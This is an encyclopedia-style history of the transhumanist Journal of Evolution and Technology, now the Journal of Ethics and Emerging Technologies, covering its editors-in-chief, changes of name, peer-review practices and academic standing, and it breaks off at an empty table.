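# The editors of the Journal of Evolution and Technology and how they directed it

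## The journal and its succession of editors

The *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (JEET) is an open-access academic journal about how technologies such as genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology may change human life, and which of those changes would be ethically desirable. It is peer-reviewed, so experts in a submission's field assess it before the editor decides whether to publish it. The journal began in March 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism* (JoT) and became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (JET) in July 2001. The volume numbering continued through the name changes. *About the Journal*, the journal's front page, lists the current issue under volume 36 (2026).

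### Transhumanism and the journal's two publishers

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, calls it "a loosely defined movement" and says its concerns include both existing technologies, such as genetic engineering, and anticipated ones, such as molecular nanotechnology. Transhumanists also discuss the posthuman, a being whose capacities so far exceed ours that the word "human" may no longer fit.

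The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in early 1998, according to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. That year they also founded its first publisher, the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), a membership organisation that was free to join online and later renamed itself Humanity+. Much of what is known about the journal's first years comes from the Extropians list, an email discussion list run by the Extropy Institute, another transhumanist organisation. The early editors used the list to announce new papers, recruit reviewers and argue about the journal's name, and its archives preserve their dated, signed posts.

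In November 2004 the journal passed from the WTA to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which still publishes it. The IEET is a non-profit think tank, registered in Connecticut, that studies how emerging technologies affect individuals and societies and tries to influence policy on them. According to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes incorporated the institute in 2004.

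The change of publisher therefore kept the journal with people who already knew it. Bostrom helped found both organisations. Hughes ran both for a time. SourceWatch's wiki profile *James Hughes (sociologist)* lists him as executive director of the WTA from 2004 to 2006, and he has been executive director of the IEET since 2005.

### The editors-in-chief

The editor-in-chief sets the journal's direction and makes the final decisions, and a managing editor runs production. Five people have served as editor-in-chief, over six terms. Bostrom, Mark Walker and Russell Blackford are philosophers, Robin Hanson is an economist and Hughes is a sociologist.

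| Editor-in-chief | Dates | Publisher | Name of the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Early 1998 to October 1998 at the latest | WTA | JoT |
| Robin Hanson | By October 1998 to March 2001 at the latest | WTA | JoT |
| Mark Walker (first term) | By March 2001 to at least April 2003 | WTA | JoT, then JET from July 2001 |
| James Hughes | Start unknown; until January 2008 at the latest | IEET (and the WTA, if he began before November 2004) | JET |
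| Russell Blackford | January 2008 to 2021 | IEET | JET |
| Mark Walker (second term) | 2021 or later to the present | IEET | JEET |

When the journal started, Bostrom was in the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics. He told the Extropians list on 23 March 1998 that the first issue was out (Bostrom 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). It contained one paper, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which the journal had received in December 1997, so some preparation had begun by then. On 14 June Bostrom announced a second paper, by Hanson (Bostrom 1998, *Volume 2 of the JTH!*). He signed both posts with his university address and no editorial title. The evidence that he was editor-in-chief comes from later lists of the journal's editors, which all put him first.

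By 20 October 1998, less than seven months after the first issue, Hanson had taken over as editor, and the journal had published only those two papers.

Bostrom is nevertheless closely associated with the journal, mostly because of what he did for it afterwards. He was still advising in July 2001, when the board chose the name *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Walker (2001) mentions in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology* that the name was one of Bostrom's suggestions. In March 2002, when Walker was editor, the journal published Bostrom's paper on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. By the spring of 2003 Bostrom was a research fellow at Oxford, and a conference programme introduced him as the founder of the WTA without mentioning the journal.

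In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson introduced himself to the Extropians list as "the new chief editor" and asked people with relevant expertise to come forward. He was then a postdoctoral scholar in health policy at the School of Public Health in Berkeley, on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme, and had received his doctorate from the California Institute of Technology that year. His online CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists earlier degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, then nine years of research in machine learning and Bayesian statistics at Lockheed and NASA. He had also written about how scientific work is judged, including a 1995 article comparing peer review with prizes for information.

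Hanson gave up the editorship sometime between his October 1998 post and March 2001. He moved to George Mason University as an economist in 1999, and his CV omits the editorship, though it lists associate editorships at three other journals. The table of contents in the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003) lists three more volumes after his appeal, one in December 1998 and two at the end of 1999. No papers followed for nineteen months, so the journal was probably close to dormant for part of the period when he could have left.

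Walker had taken over by 24 March 2001, when he wrote in *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism* (Walker, 2001), "I have taken over as Editor-in-Chief". He referred readers to an earlier WTA announcement of the change and promised to continue his predecessors' editorial policy. He held a doctorate from the Australian National University (1994) and was a research associate at Trinity College in the University of Toronto. On 19 July 2001 he signed as editor-in-chief when he announced the new name in *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2001). He also signed as editor-in-chief that September in *The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2001) and the following March in *New Volume of the Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2002).

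The last dated evidence of this first term is the programme of a transhumanist conference at Yale, planned for 27 to 29 June 2003. Hughes, the next editor, circulated the programme on 11 April in *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003). It lists Walker as editor of JET.

### The missing first term

The journal's own history omits Walker's earlier term as editor. The history page of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists five editors-in-chief in the order Bostrom, Hanson, Hughes, Blackford and "(currently)" Walker, which suggests that Hughes directly followed Hanson and that Walker was new to the post when he succeeded Blackford. But in his first editorial, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), Blackford named Bostrom, Hanson, Walker and Hughes as his "four distinguished predecessors". He gave the same names in the same order in *Transhumanism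 and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014), where he looked back on the journal's first decade with the IEET.

Walker's posts settle the question in Blackford's favour. He wrote them at the time about his own job, signing them as editor-in-chief over a full year, and the Yale programme also supports them. The history page is right that five people have held the post, but wrong to give Walker one term instead of two.

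The page makes a second error about the same years by dating the name *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to November 2004, when the IEET took over. Walker had announced that name more than three years earlier, and the Yale programme used it in 2003. The page is therefore a weak guide to the period between Hanson and the IEET. Its date for the change of publisher is more reliable, since Blackford's editorial also gives November 2004.

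### From Hughes to Walker's return

Hughes received his doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago in 1994 and spent five years there as assistant director of research at a centre for clinical medical ethics. While he was editor, he worked at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, which has no connection with Walker's Trinity College in Toronto. His main post was in the office that gathers and analyses data about the college, and he also taught health policy. A speaker's biography in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes him as a bioethicist as well as a sociologist.

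No known source gives the date Hughes succeeded Walker, but it must be after April 2003. A footer on the journal's website with a 2004 copyright line names the IEET as publisher and gives Hughes's Hartford office as the postal address, so he was handling the journal's affairs by about then. The address is weak evidence that he was editor, however, because he also ran the IEET. The journal's move to the IEET would have been a natural time to change editors, but nothing confirms that the two happened together.

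The end of Hughes's term is easier to date. In *James J. Hughes CV*, he lists himself as associate editor of JET from 2007 and, like Hanson, omits his time as editor-in-chief. If the year is right, Hughes had probably stepped back before Blackford's appointment in January 2008. That would fit Blackford's remark that a backlog of papers had built up during "a transitional period in the editorial team", which appears in the IEET's *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), a notice introducing the editorial of the same name. There is no sign that anyone else held the post between them; Blackford still referred to Hughes in 2015 as the "immediate past editor-in-chief".

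Blackford's appointment is the best documented of the six because he gave the month himself, first in 2008 and again in *Seven Years and Counting* (Blackford 2015). He is an Australian philosopher who has also worked as a lawyer and as a science fiction writer and critic. His books are mainly on legal, moral and political philosophy and on bioethics, and include *Humanity Enhanced* (2014), about genetic choice in liberal democracies. By 2014 he was a fellow of the IEET and a conjoint lecturer, an affiliated rather than regular position, at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales.

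The *Short Bio* on a Romanian university's website lists Blackford as editor-in-chief from 2008 to 2021, about thirteen years, whereas his four predecessors together served less than ten. No known source explains why he left. The 2015 editorial shows that the work was heavy. Blackford closed the journal to new submissions for the rest of that year because of a large backlog, which he attributed partly to the difficulty of finding expert advice across so many disciplines and partly to other responsibilities in his life. That was six years before he gave up the post, too early to explain his departure.

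All the later editors came from the small circle around the journal. Hanson had written its second paper before he edited it. Hughes wrote the first paper to appear under the name JET, in July 2001. Blackford was on the Extropians list that same week and joined the discussion that followed the renaming (Blackford 2001, *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*). Hughes stayed on as associate editor under Blackford, and a later version of his *James J. Hughes CV* lists overseeing JEET among his duties as executive director of the IEET.

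Walker had stayed involved too, sitting on the board of the WTA from 2002 to 2006. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Mark Walker*, a biography from the years between his two terms as editor, lists him on both the editorial board of JET and the board of directors of the IEET. By then he had moved to New Mexico State University, where he is now a professor and holds an endowed chair. The university's *Mark Walker* lists his fields as epistemology, ethics and the philosophy of religion and of science, with a special interest in the ethics of emerging technologies.

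The front page of JEET lists him as editor-in-chief in 2026. His second term began in 2021 or later if the dates for Blackford are right, but no known source gives the month or year of his return, or the reason for it.

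## The search for academic respectability in name and scope

The journal grew out of a problem that Bostrom described five months before its first issue. On 25 October 1997, he told the Extropians list about a new website of academic texts. Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Foundations of Transhumanism* that it was time to do transhumanism "systematically and in a way that is academically respectable". He thought that transhumanists had explained their ideas fairly well to the general public, but that a student who wanted to write a master's thesis on the subject would struggle to convince her professors that it was more than science fiction and "entertaining speculation". Several people in that position had written to him.

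Bostrom had trouble filling the site because few transhumanist texts were the kind an academic journal would publish. He linked to works such as *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular nanotechnology, which he rated highly but considered "not really academic". Where he found nothing suitable, he sometimes put in a short paper of his own as a placeholder.

The WTA soon adopted a more ambitious version of the same aim. According to the mission statement that Bostrom posted on 2 February 1998, its founders wanted to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Publishing the journal was first on the list of the association's activities. However, transhumanists lacked the agreed subject that a discipline needs.

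### Hanson, More and "academic-style transhumanism"

The disagreement became public in October 1998, when Hanson had just become editor. He and Bostrom had been discussing definitions privately, and at Bostrom's suggestion Hanson posted his proposal to the Extropians list. *Defining Transhumanism* (Hanson 1998) defined transhumanism as the prediction that, within a century or two, new technologies will probably have changed the world so much that our descendants are in many ways no longer "human". The definition was purely factual and left open whether the change would be good.

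Hanson defended this choice by observing that hardly anyone seemed to expect drastic technological change and think it terrible. He suggested three possible explanations. Perhaps almost everyone who accepts the prediction naturally accepts the values too, in which case the prediction alone is enough to identify transhumanists. Perhaps pessimists prefer not to think about the future, so optimists do most of the talking. Or perhaps wishful thinking leads people who would welcome the change to believe in it, and people who would hate it to decide that it is unlikely. Only the first explanation supports his definition. The third would mean that transhumanists' forecasts rest partly on their hopes.

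The philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, replied the same day in *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (More, 1998). On points of detail, he said that many transhumanists expected to stop being human themselves, not just their descendants, and that someone who thought the change would take 500 years could still be a transhumanist. His main objection was that the definition left out values. He argued that transhumanism had grown out of humanism, which would not be humanism without its values, and that the bare belief that a great change is coming belongs to "future studies". More had defined the word in terms of values since 1990. His latest version, revised earlier in 1998, applied to philosophies of life that aim to speed up human development past its present limits by rational means. He argued that this definition already implied the factual belief, since nobody would try to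 become posthuman if they thought it impossible.

More also said he knew of people who expected the change and feared it, and later events support him. The IEET's *Notes from the Future*, a 2021 letter to supporters, says that when the institute started in 2004, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama were denouncing enhancement technologies as the end of humanity. Under Hanson's first definition, a critic who thought such technologies were likely to transform the species would count as a transhumanist.

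Hanson replied the next day that his new job had started him thinking about what "academic-style transhumanism" should mean. He wanted to emphasise whatever academics would find interesting and could study with their own tools, while "avoiding academic hot buttons". More's wording did not suit him because, he wrote, academics do not regard philosophies of life as particularly academic, and More was "coy" about which limitations people were supposed to overcome.

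Hanson nevertheless accepted that people strongly associate the word with values, and "for now" he added a clause saying that the change is probably not a bad thing. This was much weaker than More's talk of seeking the change, and Hanson remained suspicious of how neatly the forecast and the approval went together. He also kept a time limit, because he thought most thoughtful people would admit that such changes are possible over a billion years. Half an hour later he revised the definition again so that only "many" of our descendants need change, but he kept the clause about values.

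More also changed his position slightly. That afternoon, More (1998) posted new definitions that named the limitations, including lifespan and intelligence, and added a version for anyone who needed one without values. Even that version described people as able to "overcome human limitations", which is not quite neutral. They never settled the matter, and Hanson said twice that he was not proposing anything official. The exchange is evidence of how Hanson thought about the journal's subject, but it does not establish what he accepted or rejected as editor.

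### Walker's programme of 2001

Walker approached the problem by deciding who the readers should be. In the plan he posted in March 2001, he said the journal's goal was to further academic research on transhumanist issues. Its target audience was "University academics, scientists and technologists" who wanted to think seriously about those issues. Other readers would be welcome, but he believed that a journal that did not focus on its intended audience was likely to fail. He saw the journal as the only activity of the WTA, the Extropy Institute and related groups that was specifically for academic research.

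The plan included publishing research papers and book reviews. Papers could come from any discipline and take any position. The books did not have to be about transhumanism, as long as the reviewer could show they were relevant to it.

The rest of the plan was educational. Walker admitted that transhumanism was "not exactly academic mainstream", but he found it difficult to think of a field with no bearing on it. Even a student of medieval theology might have something to say about superintelligence, because medieval theologians had discussed the intelligence of God. He therefore wanted survey articles, with titles such as "Economics and Transhumanism", that would relate the main questions of a discipline to transhumanist concerns at a level an advanced undergraduate could follow. Hughes had agreed to look into writing one on bioethics, which Walker hoped would interest younger bioethicists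 in particular.

He also suggested an encyclopedia of transhumanism, modelled on the online *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, to help newcomers get from the introductory material on transhumanist websites to the level of discussion on the Extropians list. The surveys and the encyclopedia were the parts of the programme that came closest to helping Bostrom's master's student, since they could have shown her professors how the subject connected with their own fields.

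Walker published research papers, announcing one in July 2001, another in September and two more the following March. That March, Walker (2002) also reported in *New Issues of JET* that a symposium on "practical cosmology" was taking shape. Book reviews from these years are harder to trace. Walker asked for them in July 2001 and again in September, when he also invited open peer commentary (signed responses by readers). Reviews had become normal by 2014, when Blackford listed them among the usual contents of an issue.

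It is unclear what became of the educational plans, or whether Walker found the volunteers he wanted for the encyclopedia. Hughes's paper of July 2001 was about cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, so it was not the general survey that Walker had described. The literature reviews that the journal publishes today have a different purpose. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Submissions* page, authors should use them to report recent progress in an area of research, whereas Walker wanted his surveys to persuade a discipline to take up a new subject.

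### Dropping the word "transhumanism"

Four months after setting out this programme, Walker dropped "transhumanism" from the journal's title. He announced the new name, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, on 19 July 2001 and explained the change four days later, after a list member had called the name "media savvy". Walker agreed that public relations had motivated the change and said he had initiated it himself.

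Walker had recently given a couple of transhumanist papers at the congress of the Canadian Philosophical Association, taking care not to use the word "transhumanism". The papers led to good conversations, but when he then mentioned the word in private discussion, it was "a real conversation stopper". He had met this reaction before, and a friend at the University of Toronto had asked him whether transhumanists dress in women's clothing. He concluded that many academics found the name "flaky". The journal's board considered several other names before choosing the one Bostrom suggested.

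The philosopher David Chalmers had raised a similar worry almost four years earlier. In a message that Bostrom (1997) quoted to the list, Chalmers called the word "slightly unfortunate" because it resembled "transpersonal psychology", a branch of psychology concerned with spiritual experience. Bostrom guessed that most educated people had never heard of transpersonal psychology, but he had his own misgivings. The word made him think of classical humanism, transsexualism, transvestitism and religious trances, and not enough of hard science. Still, he thought that it was too late to change the word and that transhumanists were already giving it better connotations.

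Walker's experience suggests that Bostrom was too optimistic. The philosophers at the congress had not picked up the better connotations, and the friend's question raised one of the associations that Bostrom had listed. But Bostrom had not necessarily changed his mind by 2001. In 1997 he was talking about the name of a whole movement, which is much harder to replace than the title of a small journal. The movement kept its name. Walker could not think of a good synonym and asked the list for one.

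The new title did little to hide the journal's link to transhumanism. The WTA still published the journal, and Walker's announcements sent readers to a website called transhumanist.com. His evidence that the old title was doing harm was a few conversations, though these were with exactly the people he wanted as readers. He gave no sign that anyone had declined to write for the journal because of the title.

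There is other evidence, besides Walker's announcement, against the official history of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which credits this change of name to the IEET's takeover in 2004. A footer on the old website of the Journal of Evolution and Technology has the name beside a 2003 copyright date. The footer also has the serial number 1541-0099, which the official history lists with the supposedly new title of 2004. In the abstract of his 2008 editorial, as PhilPapers records it, Blackford wrote that "JET moved under the umbrella" of the IEET in November 2004, which implies that the journal already had its new name.

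The mistake is understandable, because the IEET avoided the word for similar reasons. In a letter to supporters (IEET 2016), Hughes explained that leaving "transhumanism" out of the institute's name had allowed other intellectuals to engage with its issues without the movement's "stigma and fractious politics". But the correct date matters to the journal's history, because committed transhumanists made the decision when the publisher was an association with "Transhumanist" in its own name.

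### Blackford's account of the title

Walker explained what was wrong with the old title, but did not say why the new one mentioned evolution. Blackford gave the word a meaning in his 2008 editorial, much of which the IEET reprinted. He wrote that the journal's thinking centered on the idea that the human species has begun, or is about to begin, a new form of evolution. Darwinian evolution works slowly, through differences in survival and reproduction, whereas in the process Blackford described, technologies "work their way inwards" and transform human bodies and minds. In 2014 he called this idea "implicit in the title". His examples ranged from genetic engineering and drugs that improve cognition to mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer.

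This is a loose use of "evolution". Parents can pass edited genes to their children, but they do not ordinarily pass on the effects of a drug that sharpens their thinking. Blackford acknowledged that he did not mean the mechanisms biologists study. As a statement of scope, the idea still did much of what Hanson had wanted. It is a claim about what is happening to human beings, and contributors can argue about whether the change is good, bad or something that "resists moral evaluation". More's objection has less force here because Blackford was describing a subject for research and did not have to say who counts as a transhumanist.

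Blackford's editorial invited contributions from almost any discipline, including law, art and theology, if they were relevant to "the human or posthuman future". It also allowed for authors outside academia. By 2015 Blackford was describing university authorship as "the default expectation", although he still accepted work from elsewhere.

He wanted critics to contribute too. In 2008 he welcomed everything from radical transhumanist visions to scepticism and concern, and in 2014 he said that the journal had published serious critiques of transhumanism alongside "radical manifestos". But he said that the journal was unusual in giving radical proponents of technology a forum to develop their ideas in detail, and that it would never cater for the same audience as "a technophobic journal such as The New ...", an American journal on technology and society.

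These two aims are compatible in principle. Blackford argued that a rigorous forum makes radical ideas available "in their strongest form for scrutiny", which helps critics as well as admirers. Critics and enthusiasts had to meet the same scholarly standards. His list of open questions included whether mind uploading even makes sense.

In practice the policy was likely to favour enthusiasts for human enhancement. By Blackford's account, they had few other places to publish such work, whereas critics could try a mainstream ethics journal or *The New Atlantis* itself. The editors could therefore expect more submissions from enthusiasts, even if they treated every submission equally. Calling another journal technophobic was also unlikely to attract the people who wrote for it. Blackford offered critics a fair hearing, but the journal still existed largely to develop the ideas they opposed. In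 2014 he addressed potential contributors as people working "at the leading edge of transhumanist thought", though the wording may reflect the IEET's request for a piece on transhumanism.

### Ethics and emerging technologies

The journal changed its name again in 2021. In *Notes from the Future*, the IEET announced that it was relaunching the journal as the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (JEET) and planned two issues for the autumn. The letter is undated, but it describes programmes that the institute was starting in 2021. The first number of volume 31, *Special Issue* (2021), appeared on 2 December that year. The website doesn't show which issue was the first under the new name, because it applies that name to older issues too. For example, its recommended citation for Blackford's 2015 editorial places the editorial in JEET.

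The IEET gave no reason for the new name in the letter, and its *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) mentioned the old name without explaining the change. The most likely explanation is that the institute wanted the journal's title to match its own. At the time it was reorganising its work around a bequest restricted to research on artificial intelligence and human enhancement. As part of this work, by the end of 2022 it was soliciting papers for JEET on the future of work and planning special issues on human enhancement. The stigma of "transhumanism" is a less convincing explanation, since the word had been out of the title for twenty years.

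The present aims of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies no longer mention transhumanism, evolution or a posthuman future. They begin from the belief that emerging technologies will shape future life "to an unprecedented extent". Hanson's and Blackford's versions also made predictions, but this one is much milder, and a reader can accept it without expecting a posthuman future. The suggested topics still include some of the old subjects, among them human enhancement, personal identity and artificial persons such as sentient robots. They also include the governance of technology, risk assessment, employment and research ethics, which would suit many journals of technology ethics.

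The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies now explicitly includes values in its scope, asking for reflections on "ethically desirable developments". It treats values as a question for authors to investigate, whereas More had wanted them in the definition as a commitment that transhumanists share. Besides academic articles, the journal now also invites short policy papers from representatives of governments and other organisations.

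Through both changes of name, the journal has kept its claim to publish what other journals will not. In 2015 Blackford traced the claim to the journal's founding, and according to the official history, the journal still welcomes subjects that mainstream journals shun as "too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 36 No. 1 (2026)* includes an article on the moral value of becoming a multiplanetary species, along with a review of research on information security in small digital businesses.

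## Peer review, the editorial board and academic standing

When Hanson became editor in 1998, he hoped the journal would gain a reputation for academic quality. The journal already used peer review, but its subject spanned so many disciplines that the journal was short of qualified reviewers. Hanson asked volunteers on the Extropians list to send him a paragraph describing their expertise and their reasons for claiming it, "e.g., degrees, publications, projects".

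Volunteers could therefore qualify through practical work, without a degree. But they were vouching for themselves, and Hanson had to decide whether to believe them. They also came from a transhumanist discussion list, so they probably thought the journal's subjects deserved serious attention even before they read a submission.

Volunteers could decline a paper if they lacked the time or expertise, or had a conflict of interest. Hanson wanted those who accepted to reply quickly in writing, and he reported that the slowest review so far had taken three weeks. That is fast for an academic journal, but this one had published only two papers, and he did not mention how many others it had reviewed.

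In his plan of March 2001, Walker said reviewers should check that each paper met the usual standards of clarity and method in the field or fields with which it substantially overlapped. A paper on law, for example, would have to meet the standards of law journals. He presented this as his predecessors' policy, although neither Bostrom nor Hanson is known to have put it in writing.

The rule separates a paper's subject from the quality of its argument. A law journal might reject a paper on the legal rights of uploaded minds because the topic seems absurd, but Walker could ask a lawyer whether the reasoning was competent. The rule is harder to apply to machines that nobody can build yet, because engineers normally want to test a design. They could not test the nanotechnological replacement for human blood that Robert Freitas and Christopher Phoenix described in the journal in April 2002.

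Walker's rule also requires many reviewers. The month before he published the paper on artificial blood, he had published a work of philosophy and Bostrom's paper on human extinction. Few people could have reviewed all three, and a paper that combined two fields might need a specialist from each.

### Backlogs and the closure of 2015

Blackford had to deal with delays in peer review throughout his first seven years as editor. In the 2008 notice from the IEET, he admitted to "teething troubles" in getting referees' reports and apologised for the delays, but thought the problems were largely solved. In 2014 he wrote that the editors were still sometimes slower than they wished in deciding whether to accept a paper, and blamed the journal's modest resources and the breadth of its subject. A year later the backlog was large again. The change of editors may explain the first backlog, but the later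 delays suggest that the journal was too broad for the few people running it.

When Blackford closed the journal to new submissions for the last four months of 2015, the editors kept considering everything they had received by the end of August. He suggested that authors planning to submit soon "might want to try other journals first", though the journal had been founded to publish work that other journals avoided.

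The editors published each article separately, usually within a week or two of accepting it, instead of waiting to fill an issue. An issue could therefore stay open for a long time. In the Journal of Evolution and Technology's *Contents*, the special issue on minds and machines begins in November 2011 and ends with an afterword in May 2013. Most of the delay came before acceptance, while the editors looked for reviewers and waited for their reports, and publishing articles separately did not shorten that stage.

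The closure seems to have helped. The journal published seven articles in the first three months of 2016 and thirteen items in the whole year, including one book review. But it published only six items in 2017 and three in 2018. It is unclear whether authors submitted fewer papers, the editors rejected more or reviewing slowed again.

According to the history page of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the journal has historically accepted roughly 20% of submissions, but the page doesn't give the years or the number of papers behind this figure. The figure is consistent with Blackford's statement in 2008 that most submissions fell short of the required standard. At that rate, the twelve articles published in 2016 would represent about sixty submissions, a lot of work for a small editorial team. The rate shows that the editors were selective, but it doesn't measure the quality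 of the papers they accepted.

### Open peer commentary

The early editors wanted discussion to continue after publication. When Bostrom announced Hanson's paper in June 1998, he invited readers who felt competent to send a note "to the open peer commentary to seed the discussion". Walker later asked for commentaries too.

Peer reviewers advise the editor privately before a decision, whereas open peer commentary is visible to other readers, who can judge it. Commentary suited a journal with too few reviewers because a reader from a neighbouring field could point out a mistake that the reviewers had missed. But it could not keep a bad paper out of the journal, and it depended on readers being willing to reply.

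It is not clear how many articles received published responses in the early years. The February 2006 issue included both an article on technology and the decline of communities and a response to it by Philip Chaston. In January 2010 the journal published three peer commentaries, one of them by Max More, on Nietzsche and transhumanism, the subject of a March 2009 article by the philosopher Stefan Sorgner. JEET still publishes responses, in the more conventional form of letters to the editor of up to 1,000 words.

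### The procedure at JEET

The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies (JEET) now sets out detailed rules on its submissions page. The editor-in-chief first checks whether a manuscript meets the journal's standards and can reject it without review. The editors also use software to check for plagiarism. A manuscript that passes goes to at least two independent experts, who may include members of the editorial board or people the author has suggested.

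Review is double-blind, which normally means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Reviewers may not put any part of a manuscript into a generative AI tool. After review, the editor-in-chief can accept the paper subject to minor revisions, ask for major ones, reject it but encourage the author to resubmit, or reject it outright. An author can appeal a rejection, but the appeal goes to the same editor-in-chief who rejected the paper. A second rejection is final.

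The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies charges authors no fees, according to its front page. It therefore earns nothing by accepting a weak paper, unlike journals that charge for publication.

It is unclear when JET began using double-blind review. The IEET's *Call for Manuscripts* (2019) described the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* as the first double-blind journal "explicitly dedicated to the posthuman". This is weak evidence that the IEET's own journal, JET, was not yet double-blind, because the description may have excluded JET only for having a broader subject.

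Reviewers should not have published with any of a paper's authors in the past five years, nor currently work or collaborate with the authors' institutions. This is a sensible protection, but it makes reviewers harder to find in a small field. For example, Hanson's online CV lists a 2019 paper with fourteen authors on the long-term future of civilisation. Six of them, including Hanson, had written for the journal. Under the present rule, none of those six could have reviewed another's work for the next five years. In a small field, a reviewer may also recognise an anonymous author from the argument.

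### The editorial board and managing editors

The old website of the Journal of Evolution and Technology linked to a page about the editorial board, but no list of its members from any date is known. Walker is the only member confirmed by another record. He was also a director of the IEET, which shows that the same person could help direct both the journal and its publisher. His case does not show how common this was or which other disciplines the board covered.

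In September 2001 Walker welcomed Kathryn Aegis as web editor. By 2015 Marcelo Rinesi was managing editor, and Blackford thanked him for his efficiency.

Steven Umbrello is the present managing editor. A record on TU Delft's research portal, titled *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, dates his appointment to March 2021, the year the journal was relaunched as JEET, and lists him in the university's ethics and philosophy of technology group. He has also been managing director of the IEET, according to its announcement that he would co-edit the *International Journal of Technoethics*.

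These overlapping jobs matter because JEET promises editorial independence. Its rules forbid the IEET to interfere in editorial decisions and bar the institute's staff from deciding which papers to accept. Umbrello can hold both jobs without breaking the rule on staff if he leaves acceptance to Walker and the board. Hughes's position under Blackford, as both head of the institute and associate editor, is harder to reconcile with that rule. But the rule may not have existed then, and it is not known whether Hughes took part in decisions on individual papers.

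### Editors as authors

An obvious objection to peer review at the Journal of Evolution and Technology is that transhumanists were reviewing one another, and the journal's early contents list supports this objection. The first twelve volumes each consisted of one paper, and past, present or future editors-in-chief wrote five of the twelve. Hughes, Hanson, Bostrom and Walker each wrote one of the five papers published between July 2001 and March 2002, when Walker was editor-in-chief.

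Walker's paper was the only one of the twelve written by the editor-in-chief at the time. No known record shows who reviewed it or decided to publish it. Hanson had told reviewers they could decline because of a conflict of interest, but neither he nor Walker is known to have published a rule for papers by the editor.

This pattern is partly innocent, because few people were writing academic papers about transhumanism, and those who were writing them were the most likely to agree to edit a journal about it. Some of their papers would probably have appeared under any editor. But the shortage of people also made independent review harder.

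Editors continued to write for the journal, but to a lesser extent. In June 2007 it published a debate between Hanson and Hughes, who was then either editor-in-chief or associate editor. Walker contributed four articles while Blackford was editor. Hughes, while associate editor, introduced a 2014 special issue on technological unemployment and had an article in it. The journal's contents list up to the end of 2019 has five editorials and five book reviews by Blackford, but no research article. Rinesi wrote two film reviews. The journal published nothing by a past or serving editor-in-chief from 2016 to 2019.

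Blackford did not answer this objection directly in his editorials. He relied on the journal's academic standards and its openness to critics. It did publish some critics, including the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who had written a book arguing against radical human enhancement and contributed in 2010, 2011 and 2016. This is good evidence that authors did not have to share the editors' views, but it does not resolve the narrower worry that an editor's own paper might have been accepted more easily.

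The present rules address that worry by barring editors from handling their own work, which must go to at least two independent outside reviewers. Board members without a conflict of interest then make the decision. If the editors follow these rules, Walker could not decide on his own paper today. But the rules do not require these board members to come from outside the IEET, so an editor's colleague there might still make the decision unless the board treated their connection as a conflict.

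### Standing outside the journal

Hanson's CV gives some independent evidence that the journal's reviewing may have changed, but two papers by one author are not enough to show that it did. He marks each of his publications as peer reviewed, edited or "other". He lists his June 1998 paper in the journal as edited and his September 2001 paper as peer reviewed, yet in October 1998 he had told the Extropians list that the journal used peer review. Perhaps Bostrom accepted the first paper without outside reviewers, or perhaps Hanson did not consider the early process rigorous enough to count. He may also have misremembered, since this version of the CV dates from more than twenty years later.

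The CV also gives citation counts as of April 2022: 67 for the peer-reviewed 2001 paper, 12 for the 1998 paper and 7 for the debate with Hughes. "The Great Filter", an essay that Hanson listed under "other", had 109, so a paper could attract attention without a journal's approval. In 2008 Blackford described the journal's articles as frequently cited in discussions of the human or posthuman future. That is plausible, but it is little evidence of their influence elsewhere.

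The journal has no known national ranking or impact factor. Its listings in PhilPapers and the ISSN Portal are not judgements of quality. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, covers at least some of the journal's contents. The ISSN Portal, the international register of serial publications, records that the Library of Congress has preserved part of the journal.

AMSER, a catalogue of educational resources, carries a brief outside assessment of the journal from the Internet Scout archives. It describes the journal's topics as "somewhat edgy" and often avoided by mainstream journals, but adds that the articles come from reputable sources, such as university faculty and members of research institutions. The assessment is mildly favourable, but it relies on the authors' affiliations and does not evaluate their arguments.

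At least one article was also reprinted in a university textbook. Michael Rectenwald and Lisa Carl included a slightly edited version of Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) in *Academic Writing Across the Disciplines* (Pearson Longman, 2011). Bostrom was already well known by then, so the choice may reflect his reputation more than the journal's.

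## What each editor published

The journal's contents moved from forecasts and engineering designs to philosophy, and later towards the ethics of technology. The table below sorts research articles by title into three groups. Futurism covers forecasts, technical designs and empirical studies of new or expected technologies. Philosophy covers minds, persons, what it means to be human, religion, history and culture. Ethics and policy covers what people should do and what governments should allow or pay for. The counts leave out editorials, introductions, reviews, interviews, commentaries and short policy papers.

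| Volumes | Editor-in-chief | Futurism | Philosophy | Ethics and policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
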